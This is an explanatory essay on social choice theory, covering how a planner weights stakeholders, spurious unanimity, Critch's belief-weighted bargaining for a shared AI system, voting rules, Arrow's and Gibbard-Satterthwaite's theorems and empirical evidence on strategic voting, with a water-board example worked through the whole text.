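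To choose weights on better grounds, the planner has to compare one person's gain with another's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people do this all the time, as when they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. Sceptics such as Arrow object that nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi answers that a person's utility depends on circumstances and psychological traits, through laws that are the same for everyone. A comparison is then an estimate of what those laws imply, and it can be badly wrong without being meaningless. He thought such estimates feasible for ordinary pleasures and calamities but conceded that he might never know whether the admirers of some esoteric art really enjoyed it. The board could therefore probably compare a dead orchard with a month of water rationing, but it would find it harder to place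 the trust's attachment to the river on the same scale. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests using the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as the unit for such comparisons.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen thought that a planner could be justified in using comparisons of people's welfare as well as rankings. But he objected that Harsanyi's theorem adds up the wrong quantity, an argument John Weymark developed. Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles, while utilitarians want the greatest total well-being. Suppose people dislike risk so much that their utility is the square root of their well-being. One option gives two people well-being of 64 and 0, and another gives them 25 each. The first has more total well-being, 64 against 50, but the second has the higher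 sum of utilities, 10 against 8.

Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise meaning before decision theory, so there was none for Harsanyi to miss. People could say that one outcome was better for someone than another, but ordinary usage didn't determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Choices between gambles offer one way to fix the scale, so she regards the dispute as one about words. Her reply is convincing only if no other scale has a better claim to be called well-being, and a scale based on Ng's noticeable increments might. Her defence also concerns how to measure gains within one person's life, so the planner still needs a way to weight different people.

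### Sum, product and worst-off rules

A planner who cares about how gains are spread can use a different formula. The product rule multiplies everyone's utilities, much as Nash's solution multiplies their gains over the fallback. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) with defining the product rule as a measure of social welfare. The worst-off rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the lowest individual utility.

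Suppose four people must choose between an option worth 2 to each of them and one worth 3 to two of them and 1 to the other two.

| Rule | Equal option | Unequal option | What the lucky pair must each get before the rule favours the unequal option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 | More than 3 |
| Product | 16 | 9 | More than 4 |
| Worst-off | 2 | 1 | No amount is enough |

Under the sum rule, it makes no difference how the 8 points are divided. Under the product rule, doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Under the worst-off rule, no benefit to the lucky pair, however large, can justify taking a single point from the others. That is hard to defend when the point is trivial, but easier when losing it means going without drinking water.

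The rules also need different information. To use the sum, the planner needs a common unit but not a common zero. Suppose the planner starts the unlucky pair's scale 10 points lower, so that their scores of 2 and 1 become 12 and 11. The sums still tie, at 28 each, but the product now favours the unequal option by 1,089 to 576, and so does the worst-off rule, by 3 to 2. Anyone who chooses the product or the worst-off rule to avoid arguing about units has to argue about what counts as zero, or about who is worse off than whom. Rankings alone can't supply any of this information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how training AI on limited preference data can reduce welfare.

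### Agreement for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts. Real stakeholders often disagree about what will happen, and adding up their expected gains can then produce a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose a proposed canal would help the farmers in a drought and the town in a wet year:

| | Drought | Wet year | Own estimate of the chance of drought | Expected gain |
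|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | +10 | −10 | 0.9 | +8 |
| Town | −10 | +10 | 0.1 | +8 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | | +16 |

Both sides want the canal, although it only moves value from one to the other. If it also took 1 point from each side, both would still expect to gain 7, even though their combined total would certainly fall by 2.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls such agreement spurious unanimity. His example is a bridge between a poor country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons for a decision and can take them only from the people concerned. Since their reasons conflict, their agreement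 supports neither building the bridge nor leaving it unbuilt.

A planner with a single forecast can't simply accept such agreements. If the planner weights the farmers and the town equally, the canal is worth zero whatever the chance of drought. It looks worthwhile only to a planner who gives one side more weight and also leans towards that side's forecast. Mongin proved more generally that when people differ in both utilities and beliefs, a planner who maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous strict preference must copy either one person's utilities or one person's probabilities. Under the stronger form of the Pareto principle that Harsanyi's theorem uses, no such planner exists.

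Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, escape the impossibility by requiring the planner to respect unanimity only between options whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They proved that the planner must then use a weighted sum of the stakeholders' utilities and, separately, a weighted sum of their probabilities, with probability weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, the planner puts the chance of drought at 0.5 and values the canal at zero, or at −2 with the extra cost. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society can't cite the unanimity to justify such deals, but not that it should forbid them.

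Averaging beliefs has its own weakness, because it can miss what people's private information shows when combined. Mongin gives the example of an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it secretly and put it back. A planner then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both answer 10 per cent, the average is 10 per cent too. But both must have drawn white balls, so the planner should be certain that the number is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* makes a similar criticism of the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use, which can force the planner to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop after pooling their information. The two people in the urn example would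 correct themselves if they heard each other's answers, so a board should have its members compare forecasts before it averages them.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a test that doesn't require the planner to choose a forecast. They accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but are wary of trades based on incompatible beliefs, because at least one side must be mistaken. Under their test, unanimity counts only if some single belief would lead everyone to favour the deal. The canal fails because the farmers gain only if the chance of drought is above 0.5 and the town gains only if it is below. The swap of June water for August water passes because the two sides have different needs.

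Mongin would go further and disregard unanimity even when everyone agrees about the consequences, if people like and dislike opposite parts of the plan. That seems too strict. The Colorado agreement on HIV combined measures each side wanted with measures it disliked, and a planner who gave no weight to both sides' acceptance would ignore one of the agreement's main merits.

### Shifting weight to the better forecaster

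Stakeholders may want to bet with each other even when a planner judging from outside can dismiss the bet. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studied what two parties would agree to if they were building a machine to act for both of them. Critch hoped to make it easier for rival states or companies to share one AI system instead of racing to build their own. The parties choose a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after each possible series of observations. Critch counts a policy as efficient if no other policy looks better to one party without looking worse to the other, when each judges by its own beliefs.

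He proved that fixed weights are generally not efficient in this sense. To be efficient, the machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine later observed. Suppose the farmers and the town start with weights of 0.5 each. After a drought, the farmers' weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the town's 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. If neither side changes its forecast, a second drought raises the farmers' weight to about 0.99, while a wet year instead makes the two weights equal again.

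This follows from how the parties value the policy in advance. For each kind of weather, the policy's score includes the farmers' weight times their probability for that weather times their utility, plus the same product for the town. The machine can choose a separate action for each kind of weather, so it gets the highest total score by maximizing each of these sums. In each sum, a party's starting weight times its probability acts as the new weight on its utility.

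*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. If a robot splits the cake, both get 20. If it bets the whole cake on the colour and gives it to whoever was right, both expect 27, which no fixed weights can achieve for both. But the split always produces a total of 40, and the bet always produces 30. The policy that is efficient by the parties' own beliefs therefore loses a quarter of the total value, and it fails the no-betting test. Critch's theorem describes what optimistic parties will want to sign, and that is a poor guide to what will be good for them.

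The side that loses the bet may also refuse to honor the contract. Suppose the board has 12 units of water to divide after the drought, each worth the same to both sides. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give all of it to the farmers. If the town's fallback is still 4 units, it does better by leaving. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and Critch lists fallbacks among the problems his theorem doesn't address. Farmers who expect the town to leave shouldn't give up much for its promise. The contract could instead guarantee each side its fallback, which would give the town 4 units and the farmers 8. That makes the bet smaller, but the town no longer gains by leaving.

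The town could also argue that it was unlucky rather than wrong, since something with a 10 per cent chance should happen one year in ten. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point to company bylaws that set out in advance how directors can leave after a disagreement they can't resolve. They also warn that if machines can always find plans that work around people's disagreements, people may have less reason to find out who is right. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the farmers' forecast comes from decades of rainfall records, the town should ask to see those records before it bets its water on a wet year.

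## Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

Voters only have to state which options they prefer, whereas a planner who adds up people's gains needs a common unit to measure them. With two options, the case for majority rule is very strong. With three or more, reasonable rules can produce different results, and Arrow's theorem limits what any of them can achieve.

### Two options

Suppose the board has already rejected plan C. The four farmers prefer A, the other five members prefer B, and B wins by majority. Kenneth May defined anonymity and neutrality, and proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that satisfies both conditions and positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that an option never does worse when a member switches to it, and that a single switch breaks a tie in its favor.

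The proof is short. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose a rule let A win with four votes against five. By neutrality, B would also win with four votes against five. By positive responsiveness, A would still win with five votes against four, so the rule would have to elect both A and B on that vote, which is a contradiction. If some members abstain and the votes are equal, neutrality requires a tie, and one more vote for either side breaks it.

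Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that almost all common voting rules amount to majority rule when there are two options. They differ only when there are more than two.

### Four ways to count the same ballots

In the board's original rankings, the farmers' four seats rank the plans A, C, B, the town's three seats B, C, A, and the river trust's two seats C, B, A. Four well-known rules count these ballots as follows:

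| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (first choices) | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Instant runoff (final round) | 4 | 5 | out | B |
| Borda count (points) | 8 | 8 | 11 | C |
| Condorcet rule (head-to-head wins) | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

Plurality counts only first choices, so the option with the most first choices wins, however the other voters rank it. Plan A wins although five of the nine members rank it last. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports a national example from survey data on Mexico's 2000 presidential election, in which Vicente Fox won the most votes but would have lost to each of his rivals head to head.

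Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those ballots to their next choice, until one option has a majority. On the board, C is eliminated first and B then beats A. The rule stops B and C from splitting the vote against A. But an option needs enough first choices to survive the early rounds, and C has too few, even though it is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

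The 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, went the same way. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) gives the ballots for the last three candidates. Kurt Wright had 3,297 first choices, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Yet voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477, and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Kiss could even have lost by gaining support. If 750 of Wright's voters (450 who ranked nobody else and 300 who ranked Kiss second) had put Kiss first, Wright would have fallen seven votes behind Montroll and been eliminated instead. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss. The city later repealed the system.

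Such results are rare. Graham-Squire and McCune examined 182 American elections under this rule in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. A Condorcet winner lost in only two of them. A far more common problem was that voters left candidates off their ballots. In 95 of the elections, the final-round winner lacked the support of a majority of everyone who had voted.

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for a last place. C gets 4 points from the farmers, 3 from the town and 4 from the trust, for a total of 11. An option's score equals the total votes it would get in head-to-head contests with the other options. C would get five votes against A and six against B, which also makes 11. The rule therefore favours widely acceptable options. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that this gives bland options an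 advantage over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

Even the first choice of a majority can lose under the Borda count. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank the options A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. For every 100 voters, A gets 120 points and B gets 140.

The Condorcet rule elects A in that case, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. The result doesn't depend on how large the majorities are or where the losing side ranks the winner. An option can win with few first choices, as C does. The Dutch party D66 won only 12 per cent of the vote in 2017, but it beat every other party head to head in Barbaro and Kurella's data. The main problem with the rule is that there may be no Condorcet winner.

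### A majority cycle

Suppose the board votes again a year later. The farmers now prefer B to C. The river trust is alarmed by the town's plans for a new pumping station and prefers A to B.

| Group | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 4 | A | B | C |
| Town | 3 | B | C | A |
| River trust | 2 | C | A | B |

The farmers and the trust prefer A to B, so A beats B by six to three. The farmers and the town prefer B to C, so B beats C by seven to two. The town and the trust prefer C to A, so C beats A by five to four. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the board's majorities form a cycle because a different pair of groups makes up each one.

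Plurality and instant runoff both elect A here, while Borda ties A and B at 10 points, with C at 7. But whichever plan the board adopts, a majority prefers another. If members vote on the plans two at a time, the order of the votes can decide the result. Some rules resolve a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, which here is C's one-vote win over A, so they elect A.

### Arrow's theorem

The cycle might be just a flaw in majority voting that a better rule would avoid. Arrow considered every possible rule that turns the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in their modern form:

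- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always shares, whatever the other members want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each member ranks those two.

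Arrow proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The board's two sets of rankings illustrate the independence condition. In both years, the farmers prefer A to C, while the town and the trust prefer C to A. The members change only where they place B. Independence therefore requires the group to rank A and C the same way in both years. The Borda count violates this, because C leads A by 11 to 8 in the first year and A leads C by 10 to 7 in the second. Head-to-head voting satisfies it, since C beats A by 5 to 4 both times, but it produces a cycle in the second year.

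Plurality and instant runoff also violate independence. Under plurality, A leads B by four to three in the first year. If the trust moved B above C, B would lead A by five to four, even though nobody had changed how they rank A against B. Under instant runoff, C would overtake B if the farmers moved C above A, again without anyone changing how they rank B against C.

### Why every rule fails

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves the theorem by finding, for every rule without a dictator, a set of rankings for which the rule produces a cycle. A simplified version, which ignores ties, shows that any rule that meets all the conditions other than non-dictatorship must have a dictator.

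A set of members is "winning" on a pair of options if the group adopts its preference when everyone else has the opposite one. A set that wins on one pair wins on every pair. For example, suppose the farmers win when they alone prefer A to B, and that they rank the plans A, B, C while everyone else ranks them B, C, A. The group prefers A to B because the farmers win, and B to C because everyone does. To avoid a cycle, it must prefer A to C. Only the farmers prefer A to C, so they win on that pair too, and by independence they do so wherever members place B. Similar steps cover the other pairs. It also follows that whenever the members split into two camps over a pair, exactly one camp is a winning set.

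All nine members together are a winning set, by the Pareto condition. Suppose the smallest winning set has at least two members, so that it can be divided into two parts. If it consists of the farmers and the trust, for instance, neither can win alone. Under the second year's rankings, the group must prefer A to B, because the farmers and the trust do. It must also prefer B to C, because only the trust disagrees, and C to A, because only the farmers disagree, so its preferences form a cycle. The same argument works for any set of two or more people, so the smallest winning set must be a single person.

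Suppose this person is one of the farmers. She wins when the other eight members all oppose her, but she might still lose to a smaller set, such as the town. Suppose the town does beat her, and that she ranks the plans C, A, B, while the town ranks them B, C, A and everyone else ranks them C, B, A. The group then prefers A to B because she wins against everyone else, B to C because the town wins, and C to A because everyone does. This is another cycle, so the town can't be a winning set, and neither can any other set that leaves her out. The group therefore follows her on every pair, which makes her a dictator.

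D'Antoni also works through the case of three people and three options by listing the rules. There are more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways to assign a group ranking to every combination of three people's rankings, but the Pareto and independence conditions leave only eight candidate rules. Three are dictatorships, one is majority rule, and one sides with the minority. Each of the other three contradicts one particular person unless everyone agrees. Every rule except the dictatorships produces a cycle for some set of rankings. D'Antoni's proof assumes that voters are never indifferent between options. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports that Livson and Prokopenko later extended the approach to the full theorem.

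### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible set of rankings, so an individual vote can still produce a consistent order. In the first year, for example, the board's majorities rank the plans C, B, A without a cycle.

Ordinary voting rules have no dictator because they violate one of Arrow's other conditions instead, so the theorem doesn't show that elections are secretly dictatorships. The word "dictator" can also mislead when the possible rankings are limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a conformist on a committee of three who always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. He fits Arrow's definition of a dictator because he is always on the winning side, but he has no influence of his own.

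The theorem's practical importance depends on whether all five conditions are worth insisting on. Arrow defended the independence condition with the example of a candidate who dies after the vote, arguing that people's opinions of the dead candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the living. Mackie objects that the condition also excludes options that are plainly relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have been odd to rank Bush and Gore according to voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln, but it is much less obvious that their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot, should have been ignored.

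Relaxing the ordering condition has limited benefit. Allan Gibbard studied rules under which the group's strict preferences must be consistent but its ties need not be. He showed that such rules give power to an oligarchy if they meet Arrow's other conditions. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can block a group preference. If all nine board members were oligarchs, the board could rank one plan above another only by a unanimous vote.

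### Options on a line

A more promising way around Arrow's theorem is to give up unrestricted domain, because people's preferences often follow a pattern. In the first year, the board's plans fit on a line in the order A, C, B, from the most water for the farms to the most for the town. Each member has a favourite point on the line and likes plans less the further they lie from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked.

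In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences on the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites along the line. The board has four seats at A, two at C and three at B. The middle seat of the nine is the fifth, which belongs to the trust, so C wins.

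If someone proposes a move from C towards A, the trust and the town oppose it with five votes, and if the move is towards B, the trust and the farmers oppose it with six. With an even number of voters, ties can spoil the result, but adding a fixed ballot with preferences on the same line solves this.

In the second year, no arrangement of the three options along a line fits everyone's preferences. The middle option on a line can't be anyone's last choice, since each voter prefers it to at least one of the ends. The farmers now rank C last, the town ranks A last and the trust ranks B last, so none of the options can go in the middle.

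The same thing can happen when options differ in more than one way. If the plans also affected water bills differently, one member might rank them by water and another by cost. Barbaro and Kurella note that standard models with several dimensions guarantee a Condorcet winner only if voters' favourite positions have a symmetry that is very unlikely in a large election. A board may be able to avoid this by deciding the water plan and the bills separately. Discussion may also lead members to place the options along one line.

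Voters' preferences don't all have to be single-peaked to avoid a cycle. In large surveys, Barbaro and Kurella found almost every possible ranking, but voters seldom put the middle party last. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over three leading parties, and fewer than 20 per cent ranked the middle party, D66, last. This was enough to prevent a cycle, although D66 beat one rival by only 342 respondents to 327.

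### Grades and utilities

Arrow's rules use only rankings. If members grade the plans instead, a rule can satisfy versions of all five conditions adapted to grades. Under median grading, the board lists the nine grades for each plan from best to worst and takes the fifth. Suppose the members have the second year's rankings and give these grades:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers (4) | Excellent | Acceptable | Poor |
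| Town (3) | Poor | Excellent | Good |
| River trust (2) | Acceptable | Poor | Excellent |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Acceptable | Good |

Plan C wins. Median grades can't form a cycle, and the comparison between two plans depends only on their grades, so the rule satisfies the new form of independence.

But the result now depends on what people mean by the words. If the town had called C acceptable instead of good, its ranking would have been the same, but all three plans would have tied. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined form of median grading called majority judgment, insist that voters must share a common language of grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people may have very different standards for each grade, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged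 that grading lay outside his theorem and changed the nature of voting.

Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, do not escape Arrow's impossibility unless they can be compared between people. Maskin also objects that strength of preference is hard to test. If a farmer claims to prefer A to C, the board can offer him the choice and see which he takes. The only similar test of how strongly he prefers A is to offer him gambles, but his choices would also depend on his attitude to risk.

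### A weaker independence condition

Maskin argues that rankings contain some evidence about strength of preference, and that Arrow's independence condition prevents voting rules from using it. An observer who knows only how a farmer ranks the plans should expect the farmer's preference between A and C to be stronger if B is ranked between them than if B is ranked above or below both.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition. The group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each member ranks them and how many other options the member places between them. He shows that this condition still excludes plurality and instant runoff, which are both vulnerable to vote-splitting. He also proves that only the Borda count meets it along with unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and two technical requirements. The first is that small changes in the electorate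 should not cause sudden jumps in the result. The second is that if separate groups of voters produce the same ranking without ties, the top option should also win when the groups vote together.

The board's votes illustrate the idea. In the first year, the farmers rank C directly below A, so their preference for A over C counts for 1 point per seat. In the second year, they put B in between, and it counts for 2. The trust makes the opposite change. These two changes move A from 3 points behind C to 3 points ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

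Maskin's proof assumes an infinite continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups such as the board, using a condition that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the outcome.

The number of options between two others is weak evidence if someone can manipulate the list. Suppose that in the first year the town proposes two slightly worse versions of B, and every member ranks them directly below the original. With five options, a first place is worth 4 points. B now gets 26 points, C gets 23 and A gets 16, so B wins instead of C. Nobody prefers the extra plans to B, but they widen the gap between B and C on the town's ballots. Maskin's observer has no reason to treat one option differently from another, whereas the board could see that three of the five plans were nearly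 the same. If the board uses the Borda count, it needs a rule against near-duplicate proposals.

### Drawing lots

If one person ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, no option has a better claim than the others. A rule that treats both people and options equally can't choose a single winner without some random element, such as a draw that gives each option the same chance.

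The second year's cycle is less symmetrical, because the majorities differ in size. A maximal lottery takes this into account. It gives each option a probability such that, on average, at least as many members prefer the option drawn to any fixed alternative as prefer the alternative. A beats B by 3 votes, B beats C by 5, and C beats A by 1. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three plans. The lottery must then balance three comparisons:

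- Against A, drawing C gains 1 vote and drawing B loses 3, so c = 3b.
- Against B, drawing A gains 3 votes and drawing C loses 5, so 3a = 5c.
- Against C, drawing B gains 5 votes and drawing A loses 1, so a = 5b.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, plan A gets 5/9, plan B gets 1/9 and plan C gets 3/9.

When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always chooses it, so the board would adopt C in the first year. A simpler lottery, which draws one member's ballot and adopts that member's favourite, would give C only a 2/9 chance in either year.

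The probabilities can look strange, since B has more first choices than C but only a third of C's chance. A's chance also rises if B's majority over C grows, because B beats C, the only plan that beats A. The lottery is also fair only before the draw. If it picks B, six members will know they would have preferred A. This may matter less for a decision the board takes every dry year, because if the rankings stayed the same, the board could expect to use A in about five of every nine dry years, C in three and B in one.

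### How often cycles occur

Cycles are extremely rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They found only one cycle for first place, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters. The Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 per cent of cases, so the choice between these two rules would seldom have mattered.

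Real ballots give results similar to those from survey ratings, which may miss some of how people behave when they vote. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in their data.

One of the exceptions was a school board election in Oakland, California, in 2022. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the instant runoff, after officials corrected a counting error that had first given the seat to Resnick. He would also have won if officials had ignored the narrowest majority. A maximal lottery would have given him a 62 per cent chance, Manigo 33 per cent and Resnick 5 per cent. Voters might have found these odds hard to accept, since Manigo had the fewest first choices and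 Resnick the most.

Condorcet winners are less common when small groups choose among many options. Todd and Volić also examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service and found a Condorcet winner in only 73.6 per cent of them. Some of the rest may have been ties, which are common when few people vote. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers political votes, sports results and other rankings. It found a Condorcet winner in 86 per cent of all its cases, but in 37 per cent of its city rankings. City rankings may combine many unrelated qualities, which would make them less likely to fit on a line.

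A nine-member board that can invent new plans is more like the online polls than a national election. It should therefore choose a rule for breaking cycles before it knows which plan that rule would favour.

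## Strategic voting and rules that reward honesty

The counts in the previous section assumed that every ballot was honest. Members who understand a voting rule may get a result they prefer by writing down something other than their real ranking.

On the board's first-year rankings, instant runoff eliminates C and elects B, the plan the farmers like least. If the farmers all rank C first instead of A, C gets six first choices and wins immediately. The farmers therefore get a plan they prefer to B by misreporting their preferences. C also wins if only two farmers switch, because A then has only two first choices and is eliminated, and C beats B by six to three.

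This result is hard to object to, since C is the Condorcet winner and the honest count did not elect it. But strategic voting can also backfire. Under the Borda count in the second year, A and B tie at 10 points and C has 7. One farmer can break the tie in favour of A by moving B from second place to last. If all four farmers do this, B falls to 6 points, C rises to 11, and the farmers get the plan they now like least. A strategic voter has to guess both what the other members want and how they will vote.

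### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved that strategic voting is possible under every rule that picks a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, if at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator (someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins). Under any such rule, there is some set of rankings for which a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her own. With only two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help that option.

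One proof uses Arrow's theorem. Given a strategyproof rule, we can compare options A and B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each member's order between them, and seeing which one wins. One of them must win, because a strategyproof rule never elects an option if everyone prefers the same other possible winner. Now suppose the members reorder the lower options one ballot at a time, and the winner switches from A to B when one member changes her ballot. If she prefers B, she would gain by submitting the new ballot when the old one is true. If she prefers A, she would gain by submitting the old ballot when the new one is true. Both cases contradict the assumption that the rule is strategyproof, so the switch cannot happen.

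The comparison between A and B therefore depends only on how members rank those two, which is Arrow's independence condition. A similar argument shows that the comparisons never form a cycle. Arrow's theorem then implies that the resulting ranking has a dictator, so the rule has one too.

Gibbard's own theorem is broader and covers any procedure without chance, whether people submit rankings, grades, points or offers. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody can force whichever outcome she likes, then someone's best move sometimes depends on what the others do. The theorem therefore applies to grading, which Arrow's theorem does not cover. In the second-year example of median grading, C won with a median of "good". If two farmers had graded B "excellent" instead of "acceptable", B's median would have risen to "excellent" and B, which the farmers prefer to C, would have won.

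Approval voting, in which members tick the plans they find acceptable, has the same problem in a milder form. In the first year, a farmer should tick C if the close contest is between C and B, but not if it is between C and A. Either ballot would be honest, but he still has to guess which contest will be close.

The theorem doesn't establish how common such situations are. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, proved a lower bound on their frequency when voters rank the options at random. Unless a rule is very close to being strategyproof, the share of cases in which someone can gain by misreporting shrinks no faster than a fixed power of the number of voters and options. Under these conditions, opportunities to gain don't become exponentially rare as elections grow. But for nine voters and three options, the guaranteed share is below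 one in 10¹⁸⁰, and Mossel and Rácz did not try to find the best possible figure. Determining how much voters actually misreport requires empirical evidence.

### How often voters misreport

Most of the evidence comes from plurality elections, where strategic voting usually means abandoning a favourite who can't win. Fieldhouse and Fisher (2026), in *From strategic voters to strategic options*, used surveys from the four British general elections from 2015 to 2024. Voters rated how much they liked each party and how likely it was to win locally. A party counted as a strategic option if it was better placed than the voter's favourite to beat a party she liked less.

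About 28 per cent of voters had such an option, and 39 per cent of those took it. Their votes made up 10.9 per cent of all votes. The share rose from 6.5 per cent in 2015 to 14.7 per cent in 2024. The Greens were the first choice of nearly half of these voters. Studies limited to the three leading parties miss most such voters, and when Fieldhouse and Fisher restricted their data in this way, the estimate fell to 5.7 per cent.

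The voters' motives are less certain than their votes. Only 36 per cent of those who chose a strategic option said they preferred another party that had no chance of winning, and many called the party they voted for the best one. Surveys also find that voters abandon small parties about as often under proportional representation as under plurality, which is odd if they do it to avoid wasting their votes. In *Strategic voting or confounding?*, Eggers, Li and Rubenson attribute this similarity to a methodological flaw that the studies share.

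Voters can think strategically and still rarely misreport their preferences. Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, estimated from Japanese election results that 63 to 85 per cent of voters were strategic, meaning they considered how their vote might decide the contest. Only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent voted for someone other than their favourite, because the honest vote was also the best one for most strategic voters.

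Even a few such votes can greatly affect the result when contests are close. In their 2010 working paper of the same title, Kawai and Watanabe estimated that 2.4 to 5.5 per cent of voters deserted their favourite. When they simulated an election in which everyone voted sincerely, one party gained 17 to 40 of the 175 seats and another lost 20 to 45. In Britain, Labour doubled its seats in 2024 although its share of the vote rose by only 1.6 points. Miori and Green, in *The Most Disproportionate UK Election*, give tactical voting between Labour and the Liberal Democrats as one of three explanations.

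Voters who refuse to vote strategically also affect results. In French parliamentary and departmental elections, a third candidate can enter the second round with votes from more than 12.5 per cent of registered voters. According to *Expressive voting and its consequences*, from the French public policy institute IPP, third-placed candidates generally stay in, and many of their supporters vote for them again rather than for one of the top two. In 19.2 per cent of elections, this causes the defeat of whichever of the top two is ideologically closer to the third.

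A rule that rewards strategy also favours people who are good at it. *Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan, 2019) reports that about half of voters in the British elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015 cast the right strategic vote when they had most to gain from it. Older voters did so more often than younger ones, and richer voters more often than poorer ones, while education made little difference. These gaps were smaller than the gaps in turnout but favoured the same groups.

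Other rules can reduce the reward for strategic voting. In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki used the preferences of about 220,000 people in 160 election surveys to calculate what each could gain by voting strategically. With fairly good information and little strategic voting by others, the average gain was about five times larger under plurality than under instant runoff. If voters could predict the outcome precisely and everyone else was honest, more people could gain under instant runoff than under plurality, but they gained less. Those opportunities tended to disappear as information got worse or others voted strategically.

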